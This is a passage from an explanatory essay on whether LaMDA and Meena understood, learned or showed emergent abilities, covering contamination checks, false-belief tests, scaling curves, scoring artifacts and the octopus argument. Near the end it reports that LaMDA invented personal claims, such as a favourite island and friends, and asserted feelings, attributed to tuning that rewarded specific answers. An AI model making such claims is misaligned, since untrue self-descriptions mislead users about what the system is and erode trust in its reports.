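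Wei and colleagues searched the pre-training data for the test questions. They marked a question as "dirty" if it shared a run of words, usually about 13, with anything in the data, and scored FLAN again on only the clean questions. The clean scores weren't consistently lower than the original scores, which they should have been if memory had inflated the results. Among the datasets with enough clean questions to judge, only two had clean scores more than 1% lower. Both ask for the best continuation of a text, a task where having seen the sentence before would help most.

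Some datasets looked almost entirely contaminated. In DROP, a reading comprehension test, only 61 of 9,536 questions counted as clean. The researchers checked the matches by hand and found that nearly all were in the passages, which came from web pages that were also in the training data. No match included both a question and its answer. A search of this kind can therefore raise a false alarm, and it can also miss a reworded question. The researchers added that clean questions may differ in difficulty from the rest, and that the field had no established way to detect contamination.

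Wei and colleagues also repeated the experiment with smaller models. Tuning improved scores on held-out tasks for the networks with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning some 40 tasks used up all the capacity of a small network, while a large one had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

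Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters, was in the size range where tuning hurt performance. This is a reason to doubt that Meena could generalise across types of task as LaMDA's network did, though nobody ran the experiment on Meena. But size alone doesn't determine whether tuning helps. Wei and colleagues mention other researchers who improved performance on unseen tasks by tuning models of 11 billion and even 140 million parameters.

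### Learning within a conversation

In Agüera y Arcas's example, a user defines a new term, so no search of the training data is needed to show that the term is absent from it. In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. It is learning only in a loose sense, because the effect ends when the text is removed from the prompt.

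Suppose a user decides that to "plim" a word is to write it backwards and double the last letter. Plimming "cat" gives "tacc". No document from before the conversation explains plimming, so a model that gets it right must be using the definition. The problem is new, although it combines two familiar operations, reversing a word and doubling a letter.

The FLAN study also measured in-context learning in pre-trained LaMDA. On translating French into English, the network scored 7.2 with no worked examples in the prompt and 34.7 with five, about as well as FLAN. Five sentences are too few to learn French from, so the network must already have been able to translate, and the examples made clear that translation was the task. Success after a few examples can therefore mean that a model has learned something new, or only that the examples prompted it to use an ability it already had.

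Thoppilan and colleagues published a conversation that raises the same question. The user gave LaMDA a false-belief test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. In the user's story, Anthony puts a book on a table and leaves the room. Sonya comes in, moves the book to a drawer and leaves. The user asked where Anthony would look for the book when he came back.

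LaMDA answered that Anthony would look for the book in the drawer, because he expected it to be there. The answer has the right form, since it explains what Anthony does by what he expects. But in the answer, he has knowledge that only someone who had watched Sonya could have. The user told LaMDA it was wrong, and that Anthony should look on the table first because he had put the book there.

The user then told a second story, in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. When the user asked where the marble was, LaMDA correctly said it was in the box. When the user asked where Sally would look first, LaMDA said the basket, "because that is where it was when she left the room". Thoppilan and colleagues concluded that LaMDA had gained some understanding from one example.

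LaMDA's answer about Sally is right, and so is its reason. It had also just answered that the marble was in the box, so it didn't confuse what Sally believed with what was true. If it had learned from the correction that people look for things where they last saw them, that would be impressive in-context learning.

The story of Sally, Anne and the marble is the textbook version of the false-belief test. Psychologists have used it since 1985, with the same names, basket and box, and it has its own article on Wikipedia, which was part of LaMDA's training data. LaMDA failed a version with unfamiliar names, was corrected, and then passed the famous one. It could also have done this if it had learned nothing from the correction and had memorized the answer to the second story.

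The correction could also have taught LaMDA a much cruder rule, which is to name the place where the owner first put the object. That rule gives the right answer for Sally without requiring any inference about what she believes.

A few more questions could have distinguished between these explanations, but the published conversation doesn't include them. Memory would be the more likely explanation if LaMDA had answered the Sally story correctly in a fresh conversation, without the correction, and less likely if it had also answered a third story correctly, with new names and objects. If Sally had watched through the window while Anne moved the marble, the right answer would have been the box, and the crude rule would have given the wrong answer. LaMDA chose its replies partly at random, so each question would have needed many tries.

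The developers offer another transcript in the same paper as a sign of common sense, but it has a similar weakness. The user told LaMDA that a trophy would not fit in a brown suitcase because it was too big, and asked what was too big. LaMDA correctly chose the trophy. It also correctly identified the town councillors as "they" in a sentence about councillors who refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence".

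Both sentences come from the Winograd schema challenge, a well-known set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The puzzles come in pairs. If "too big" becomes "too small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, and if "they" advocated violence, the answer changes to the demonstrators. Testing both versions can catch a program that has only associated trophies with being big. The user asked only one puzzle from each pair. The full set had been public for years when Wei and colleagues reported pre-trained LaMDA's score on it. The model got 81% right, where guessing would get 50%.

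A less famous question in the same conversation is better evidence. The user asked how many times the letter t occurs in "united states of america", and LaMDA correctly said three. It is unlikely that anyone had published that count. The question is also hard for a model whose input is tokens, because the input doesn't directly show the letters inside each token. Still, the answer to such a question is nearly always a small number, so a lucky guess is quite possible.

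### Changing a familiar task

Researchers have since used such changes systematically to test models. They take a task that a model does well and alter it so that the remembered answer is wrong but the required skill is much the same. A model that has learned the skill should do nearly as well on the altered task as on the original.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this with 11 kinds of task. One was addition in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 47 is 72. In base 9, 5 and 7 make twelve, which is one nine plus three, so writing 3 and carrying 1 gives 73. Another task used a version of Python that counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0.

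GPT-4, the strongest model the researchers tested, usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the originals. The researchers asked simple control questions to check that the models had understood the changed rules. GPT-4 had learned something that carried over to base 9, but much of its success in base 10 depended on how common base 10 is, so the results fit neither pure memory nor a fully general skill.

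Austin and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern two years earlier, when LaMDA's network solved a more common programming problem instead of the one it was given. They called such mistakes "linguistic off-by-one" errors, because a small change in the words greatly changes the meaning.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, altered false-belief tests in 2023 and tried them on GPT-3.5. In one standard story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate, although she could see the popcorn.

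In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues presented ExploreToM, a program that searches for false-belief stories that a given model gets wrong. On some of these sets of stories, GPT-4o answered as few as 9% of the questions correctly. Because the program looks for weak points, that figure is close to a worst case and a poor guide to how the model would do on ordinary stories. But it does show that a model can score well on the standard tests without having a reliable ability. LaMDA was a much weaker model than GPT-4o, and its one correct answer about Sally is very weak evidence that it had such an ability.

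Another approach is to trace an answer back to training documents. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between its models' output and their trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. Researchers can use it to establish quickly whether the wording of a sentence or a line of code is new. A match doesn't prove that the model copied, because many phrases are common, and the tool can miss a paraphrase of a training document.

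In another study presented in 2025, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of five million training documents had contributed to particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, rather than searching the documents for matching words. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions but seldom the answers to mathematical problems. For mathematical problems, they tended to show how to solve problems of that kind, often with a formula or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to many different problems.

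When a model solves a short exercise correctly, "absent from the training data" probably means that the data contained the method but not the answer to that particular problem. LaMDA may well have produced its function for checking reversed numbers this way. Nobody outside Google can confirm this, because the company has not published the training data for Meena or LaMDA.

### Proofs that nobody had

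If nobody had solved a problem, there is no need to search the training data for its solution. In October 2026 an AI model solved two problems that computer scientists had worked on for decades. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) present faster algorithms for both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* and credit the discovery to Claude, Anthropic's model.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −5, −2, 1, 3, 4, for instance, −5, 1 and 4 do. The textbook method first sorts the list. Then, for each number, it moves one pointer up from the bottom of the list and another down from the top, looking for two numbers that add up to the negative of that number. Each of the n numbers needs about n steps, so the total grows as n².

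The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps.

Researchers had found only slight improvements on either, and came to assume that no algorithm could lower the exponents. They used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems must be hard too. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, so both assumptions are false. The practical gain is tiny, since n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n² for a list of a million numbers. The result matters because the exponent had seemed impossible to lower.

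Both algorithms depend on a shortcut in matrix multiplication. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about triangles in a network, which amounts to finding selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The obvious methods are to compute each wanted entry separately or to compute the whole product and ignore the rest. The new algorithm starts from a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage found in 1981, and skips the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other identities, without success.

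After Claude found the algorithm, the two researchers simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. These results can therefore be judged without relying on whether they sound right to someone, unlike an explanation of a joke.

The solution was absent from the training data both as text and as a solved problem. Recalling the literature would have pointed away from it, since researchers considered a faster algorithm very unlikely. The training data did include the type of task, because computer scientists have published many papers that speed up an algorithm by modifying an older one. It also included the ingredients. Coppersmith's method and Schönhage's identity had been in print for over forty years, and the ways of turning 3SUM and shortest paths into the triangle problem date mostly from 2010 to 2020,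 but nobody had combined them in a way that worked.

There were other such cases. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites two preprints from October 2026, one from OpenAI and one by Claude, that refute the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are to solve. It also cites a simpler refutation by two human researchers from the following month. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) also found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM within weeks, and extended it to versions of the problem with any larger odd number of terms.

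These results refute the general objection that a language model can only repeat what people have already written. A program trained to predict text can produce a new, working function, so that objection alone was not a sound reason to reject Agüera y Arcas's account.

The successes of the 2026 Claude model are much weaker evidence about what Meena and LaMDA did. That model came after five years of changes in size, training and use, and its successes can't be credited to an earlier system just because both are language models. When LaMDA tried to reverse a string in place, an exercise with many published solutions, its loop swapped the wrong items. Showing that one of LaMDA's working functions solved a new problem would require the function, the request that led to it and access to the training data. Agüera y Arcas has published neither the function nor the request.

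## What "emergent" and "in minimal form" mean

Even if the working functions LaMDA wrote were new, it matters how the model gained the ability to write them. Agüera y Arcas said in the Poggio Lab interview that Meena and LaMDA had their abilities "in a minimal form", which suggests that the abilities were weak but could grow. Many researchers call such abilities "emergent", which often suggests that they appear all at once. Agüera y Arcas's claim that only scale and tweaking remained depends on which description is right, because gradual growth is much easier to predict than a sudden jump.

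### Two senses of "emergent"

In the loose sense, an ability is emergent if a model has it without being trained for it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists this among several definitions that Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni found in the research literature. Under another, an ability is emergent if the model learned it from its pre-training data, which would cover nearly everything a language model does.

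If LaMDA could explain jokes, that was emergent in the loose sense, since its developers trained it to predict text and to give replies that people rated highly, not to explain humour. Writing code is a more doubtful case, because they chose the training data partly so that the model could generate code.

The technical sense of "emergent" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. In practice, the sign is a score that stays close to random guessing as models grow and then rises well above it. On a test with four options per question, for instance, several successively larger models might score about 25% and the next one 40%. Extending the line through the earlier scores would not have predicted the 40%.

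An ability can fit one definition but not the other. For example, a small model may do something nobody trained it to do, and a large one may suddenly succeed at a task its developers had worked on for years.

### Where LaMDA's curves rise

Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered results from several model families. LaMDA is especially useful because Google trained it in 13 sizes, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters.

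| What LaMDA could do, or benefit from | Size at which the curve rises |
| --- | --- |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit ones | 68 billion |
| Following instructions for new types of task, after instruction tuning | 68 billion |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | 68 billion |
| Solving them better still by taking the commonest of many answers | 68 billion |
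| Adding eight-digit numbers better with a scratchpad | 40 million |

The repeated figure of 68 billion is less striking given the wide gaps between the model sizes tested. Google trained the next model down, which had 29 billion parameters, with less than a fifth as much computation. In the word-problem study, the next size down was 8 billion. An ability that grew steadily between two such sizes would look like a jump on the graph. The last row also shows that the threshold depends on the method and the task, and GPT-3's curve for the three-digit arithmetic rises at only 13 billion parameters.

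The researchers also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, by how performance changed with model size. Performance rose smoothly on nearly 60 tasks and jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25. On others it jumped only with PaLM, and on some no model did better than chance.

The tasks closest to the abilities that Agüera y Arcas remembers are spread across these groups. Performance on identifying irony and detecting figures of speech jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA. Performance on describing a line of code, debugging and picking out an odd metaphor jumped only with PaLM. Performance on translating invented languages, which resembles his example of a newly defined term, improved smoothly. None of these tasks is quite the same as writing a function or explaining a joke, but the results give no reason to expect that all the abilities he lists appeared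 in the same way.

### Word problems with and without written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested five sizes of LaMDA on school mathematics. The prompt contained eight solved problems, with only the answers in the standard version and the steps as well in the other. When the prompt included steps, the model wrote out its own before answering.

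One question was how many bags of two lollipops Jean can fill if she starts with 30 lollipops and eats 2. LaMDA wrote that she had 28 left and that 28 / 2 = 14, which is correct.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on simple one-step problems, on problems with several steps, and on GSM8K, a harder set of multi-step problems with more varied wording.

| Model size | One step, answer only | One step, written out | Several steps, answer only | Several steps, written out | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, written out |
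| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 billion | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 billion | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 billion | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 68 billion | 36.5 | 40.8 | 8.7 | 32.4 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 137 billion | 73.2 | 76.2 | 7.6 | 44.9 | 6.5 | 14.3 |

The largest LaMDA solved about one GSM8K problem in fifteen when it answered directly, and one in seven (about 14%) when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers had a program redo the arithmetic in the model's equations, the score rose to 17.8%, so arithmetic mistakes caused only a small share of its errors. The small models did worse when they wrote out their reasoning, because they produced fluent steps that didn't follow from one another.

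The results on multi-step problems are the most puzzling. A model that gets 73% of single steps right should solve about 54% of two-step problems if its mistakes are independent. The largest LaMDA solved only 7.6% when it gave just the answer, so accumulated errors can't be the main reason for the low score. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 44.9%, which is roughly the rate expected for problems of two or three steps, given its one-step accuracy.

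Nye and colleagues had suggested that a model needs more computation than a single answer allows. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone was enough by having LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer, equal in length to the equation needed to solve the problem. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, no better than without the dots. Putting the explanation after the answer didn't help either, so the model had to write the actual steps before answering.

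The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found the reasoning correct in all but one or two. Of 50 wrong solutions, 46% were nearly right, with a slip in the arithmetic or one step missing. The rest misread the problem or made no sense.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the answer has L tokens. If the marker gives credit only when every token is right, the model's accuracy is about

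p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose these rows describe three models of increasing size. The number of wrong tokens falls from 5 to 1 and then to nearly zero, so a researcher who counts wrong tokens sees improvement from the start, while one who counts only perfect answers sees almost none and then a leap. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model will usually give no perfect answers, so it seems to lack the ability altogether.

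Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes aren't independent, but their tests largely came out as the formula predicts. They had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jumps disappeared when they counted how many tokens were wrong. When they added many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got answers completely right more often than chance would explain.

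On BIG-Bench, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the model's answer to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

LaMDA's answers to BIG-Bench were public, so the researchers could mark them again using the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the right answer, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 45% to 55%, the multiple-choice mark goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. With the Brier score, LaMDA's jumps on the multiple-choice tasks they examined disappeared.

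This is a strong objection to treating a jump on a graph as proof of a sudden change inside a model. Users may still see a sudden improvement, though. A function with one wrong digit may be useless, so the all-or-nothing rule fairly describes what someone asking LaMDA for code would experience. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have emergent abilities, and that they know of no studies on whether human judgement has similar thresholds.

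### Replies to the scoring objection

Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped and measured its loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on the correct answers. The loss fell with size even among models of up to about 27 billion parameters, whose scores were near random, so those models were improving in a way the scores didn't measure.

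But the same study found evidence that something changed at the threshold. On the multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together among the smaller models and separated only at the size where accuracy rose. On tasks where the model writes an answer, scores still jumped under rules that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of these rules, BLEU and ROUGE, change sharply when a model's error rate changes only a little.

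A smooth score can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that the Brier score also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. On a question with four options, a model that splits its probability equally between two wrong ones has a Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives all four an equal chance has a score of 0.75. The second model is only guessing, so a steady improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 would show no growth in the ability to pick the right answer.

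*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extended the scoring argument to the way chatbots choose their words. Meena and LaMDA drew each token from the 40 most likely, so it matters whether the right token is on that list, which loss doesn't directly measure. The paper instead uses the probability that the right token is among the k most likely. This probability improves smoothly with model size, but raising it to the power of the answer's length again produces a sudden rise, which is steeper for longer answers.

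Other researchers looked for jumps that no scoring rule could have created. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that altering a few attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, gave models abilities earlier than ordinary training would have. This is good evidence that the appearance of an ability can depend on a small internal change.

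That study also describes the quantization model, under which both sides could be right. A language model may learn thousands of separate skills, each abruptly but at a different time. Loss roughly measures the average error across all of them, so it would fall smoothly. It would then be a reliable guide to overall progress, but it wouldn't reliably predict when a model will first learn a particular skill, such as explaining a joke.

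Some apparent jumps may also share one cause. Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that larger models mainly get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and at following instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a model's results with and without examples before crediting it with a new ability. It also recommends checking whether the jump remains under a different scoring rule, and looking at easy and hard questions separately. Separating them is useful for LaMDA's word problems, where the one-step and multi-step problems have very different curves. Whether emergent abilities appear suddenly is still disputed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026).

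### A stricter definition from complexity science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to both the loose and the technical sense. In the study of complex systems, they write, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole can predict what happens without the details of the parts. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change, and a property isn't emergent just because it surprises an observer.

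Water is also a simpler case than a language model. Its molecules are nearly identical, and nobody arranged them to flow. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model separately, using a vast amount of text that people wrote. Krakauer and colleagues say that good behaviour after such training may amount to a kind of programming. They note that a program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last loop, but nobody would call the resulting jump in performance emergent.

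They would want evidence that the network had formed a compact internal model and used it. Their best-known example is a small Transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, and in which researchers found a representation of the board. They are cautious even about this example, because another study described the representation as a large bag of rules of thumb, and they think there is only weak evidence that the network relied on it.

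By this standard, nobody could establish from LaMDA's conversations or test scores that any of its abilities was emergent. Establishing that would require examining its parameters, which Google has not released. The standard may be stricter than most AI researchers need, but it separates how fast a score rises from what has changed inside the network, two questions that people often conflate when they use the word "emergent".

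Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many kinds of problem with a few adaptable ideas. A calculator has many abilities but can't adapt one to a different kind of problem. On their view, a longer list of things LaMDA could do would not by itself show intelligence, which bears on Agüera y Arcas's conclusion.

### What would count as "in minimal form"

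Agüera y Arcas didn't define the phrase. It could reasonably mean that the model succeeds only on short tasks, only in some attempts, and only with some wordings of the request. Researchers have measured all three limits at least roughly for LaMDA.

The length of the task made a large difference. Wei, Wang and colleagues asked LaMDA to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". With written steps, the largest model got 77.5% right when the name had two words, as in the worked examples, but only 13.5% when it had four. If each letter had been equally hard, it would have got about 60% right with four words, so the method itself broke down on longer names.

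A success rate has to be compared with chance. A score of 50% on yes-or-no questions is no better than guessing, but 14.3% on GSM8K is well above chance because the answer can be any number. LaMDA's network wrote a correct program in about 17% of single attempts. Both results fit the phrase "in a minimal form" well.

Rewording had less regular effects. When three people independently wrote the reasoning for the same worked examples, the largest LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. Its scores varied much more on a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. It scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50% for guessing.

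An exchange published by Thoppilan and colleagues illustrates LaMDA's instability in conversation. The user first asked for the sum of 1,736,271 and 284,617,183, and LaMDA answered correctly. The user then asked how many apples were left from 184,624 after giving 18,371 to Ben. LaMDA answered 164,292, but the correct answer is 166,253. When the user asked again with "away" in place of "to ben", LaMDA's answer changed to 6.

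An exact-match test would give both apple answers zero. But 164,292 is only about 1% too low and has three of its six digits right, so partial credit would show some ability to subtract in that answer and none in the answer of 6. The difference may be due to chance rather than to the new wording. The correct sum is also weak evidence that the network itself can do arithmetic, because LaMDA had a calculator and may have used it.

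### What each pattern lets one predict

The two notions lead to different forecasts. If a faint ability has grown steadily with model size, we can reasonably expect a larger model to have more of it. If an ability was missing from every smaller model and then suddenly appeared, we couldn't have predicted it from the earlier results, and we can't use them to predict whether or when the next ability will appear. An ability can also stop improving after it appears.

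A person can't tell these cases apart by chatting with one model. A model that has just passed a threshold and one that has been improving slowly may both succeed on short tasks some of the time. Agüera y Arcas also knew Meena, but nobody published comparable scores for it. The 2-billion-parameter LaMDA, the closest to Meena in size, solved fewer than 5% of the one-step word problems.

LaMDA's results show both patterns. The share of programming problems that its network solved at least once in 80 tries rose steadily with model size. Allowing that many tries makes weak abilities easier to detect. Scores on one-step word problems improved from the smallest model onwards, though most of the gain came after 8 billion parameters. On multi-step problems without written reasoning, LaMDA hardly improved as its size increased more than 300-fold. With written reasoning, its score jumped from 2.4%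 to 32.4% between two consecutive model sizes tested.

A flat curve is weak evidence that a model needs a new kind of mechanism. Extending the flat curve would have given a badly wrong prediction. PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of the GSM8K problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, has a similar history. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and much more training.

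These cases support Agüera y Arcas's optimism about scale, but they don't show that he could have predicted the results from LaMDA's abilities. Size also wasn't the only thing that mattered. Wei, Tay and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models were close to random, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance. This PaLM model had less than half as many parameters as LaMDA and used about half as much computation in training. The researchers suggest that its training data, which included more code and more languages, may have made the difference.

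## Whether explaining something shows understanding

In 2022, Agüera y Arcas argued from his conversations with LaMDA that it understood some of what it was talking about. This is a stronger claim than that it often answered correctly, which test scores can measure. Several well-known critics looked at similar conversations and concluded that the models understood nothing. The two sides mostly agreed about what the models wrote but disagreed about what a good or bad answer can prove.

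### The argument of the 2022 essay

Early on, Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA whether it was a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. LaMDA replied that of course it wasn't, and that it had consciousness and feelings. When he asked how he would know, it answered, "You'll just have to take my word for it", and added that he couldn't prove he wasn't a zombie either. He enjoyed the reply but wrote that the exchange proves nothing.

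He begins his case for understanding with the premise that claims about it must be testable. If no observation could show that a machine understands, we learn nothing about the machine by denying that it does. The available tests are tests of behaviour, like the ones teachers give their students. LaMDA passes some of them, so he concludes that it has some understanding, which may be anything from superficial to highly nuanced. This is why he writes that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". He would stop using the phrase "fake understanding" until someone can say how it would differ from the real kind.

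Agüera y Arcas appeals to the computing pioneer Alan Turing for the step about behaviour. When pressed to define thinking, Turing could offer only "a sort of buzzing" in his head. One would have to be the machine to be sure that it was thinking. Agüera y Arcas takes this to be the real message of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation.

This is the weakest step, because Turing's buzzing is about what thinking feels like, and a machine might grasp what a sentence means without feeling anything. Researchers can also look for evidence inside a network as well as in its behaviour, as they did with the small network that learned to play Othello.

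Passing for a person has also turned out to be a poor measure of understanding. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then choose which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, people chose it 73% of the time. But they chose ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o only 21%. GPT-4o can write programs and explain many jokes, which ELIZA can't, so a test on which they score about the same must mostly measure something other than understanding.

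The tests in the essay are better than that. In one, Alice puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves the room, and Bob hides them under a sofa cushion. Agüera y Arcas asked where Alice would look first. LaMDA said the drawer, and added that Bob had moved them. This is the best of LaMDA's published answers to such questions, because the model had no correction to learn from and the story isn't the textbook one about Sally's marble. However, the crude rule of naming the first hiding place would have produced the same answer.

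In another test, he told LaMDA, "I dropped the bowling ball on the bottle and it broke." LaMDA correctly took "it" to be the bottle. When he changed the sentence so that a violin fell on the bowling ball, LaMDA correctly said the violin broke. The right answer had moved from the object underneath to the object that fell, which rules out a guess based on word order. But the bowling ball survives both times, so a model could get both right just by having learned that bottles and violins break more often than bowling balls do. That is some knowledge, but it doesn't require picturing the accident. A harder pair of sentences would keep the same objects and change what happened to them.

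Agüera y Arcas warned in a note that LaMDA's replies were sometimes off-target or nonsensical. He presented his examples as typical, but he didn't count the failures.

### Form without meaning

The best-known argument against this view is older than LaMDA. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn meaning if its only training is to predict strings of text. They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intentions that speakers can have in using them, then meaning is a set of pairs

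M ⊆ E × I

and to understand an expression e is to work out the intention i that goes with it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intention concerns an actual window. A language model's training data contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that it has too little information to learn which intentions they go with, however much text there is.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

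The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" in similar exchanges, so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied because she assumes that whoever wrote the message meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give her a useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave the GPT-2 language model a similar plea for help, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

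The story explains well why people overrate chatbots. Meena's judges, for instance, found most of GenericBot's canned replies sensible. But the octopus's failure with the bear is a prediction, and later chatbots have contradicted it by routinely giving usable advice on problems like A's. Bender and Koller could answer that these chatbots learned from more than text, since they were also trained on images and on people's ratings of their replies. Their argument would then survive, but it would no longer apply to most of the systems people use. It wouldn't fully apply to the LaMDA that Agüera y Arcas talked to either, since its developers had tuned it on human ratings.

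Programming makes the dispute easier to settle, because the meaning of a program is what it does. Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the Java code shared on GitHub but never sees a program's inputs or outputs. By their argument, it could not learn what any of the programs do.

LaMDA's network did badly at predicting a program's output from its code, but it improved after training on records of programs running. This fits Bender and Koller's argument, because the records connected each program with its behaviour. But the records were also text. A tutorial that prints a program and its output on the same page gives a text predictor the pairs that Bender and Koller say it lacks. Ordinary language is a harder case because text doesn't contain the physical objects it describes, such as coconuts, though people do write about how much coconuts weigh and what happens when one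 falls on someone.

Agüera y Arcas makes a similar point with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and later wrote about what colours meant to her. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek, and lilac of faces she had loved and kissed. He thinks LaMDA's answer about its favourite smells, which included a spring rain shower, rests on associations of the same kind. Keller is good evidence that language can stand in for a missing sense. But she could touch a cheek and connect the word "pink" to something she already knew. LaMDA had no senses, so her case doesn't show that language can stand in for all of them.

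### Marcus and the Scrabble players

In June 2022 Agüera y Arcas wrote in *The Economist* that, while using LaMDA, he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Nonsense on Stilts* that neither LaMDA nor GPT-3 was "remotely intelligent". He wrote that they match patterns in human language and that their output means nothing, and he compared them to Scrabble players who don't speak English but have learned which English words score points.

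Gary Marcus compared LaMDA to Scrabble players who use words from a language they don't understand. The comparison doesn't fit the evidence from LaMDA, though a system could work that way. Such players know which strings of letters are words, but they couldn't say which of two objects broke, or change their answer when the objects changed, as LaMDA did. Marcus also contrasted LaMDA with car navigation systems, which do connect their data to the world, but few people would say a navigation system understands more about bottles or broken mirrors than LaMDA did.

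Marcus and Agüera y Arcas both called LaMDA's talk about itself bullshit. Agüera y Arcas used the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech that is indifferent to the truth, and he attributed it to tuning that penalised vague answers. LaMDA had never visited an island, so when he asked for its favourite, it had to make something up, and it chose Crete. Marcus took the made-up claims about friends and islands to show that there was no meaning behind any of LaMDA's words, while Agüera y Arcas thought they showed only what the developers had rewarded.

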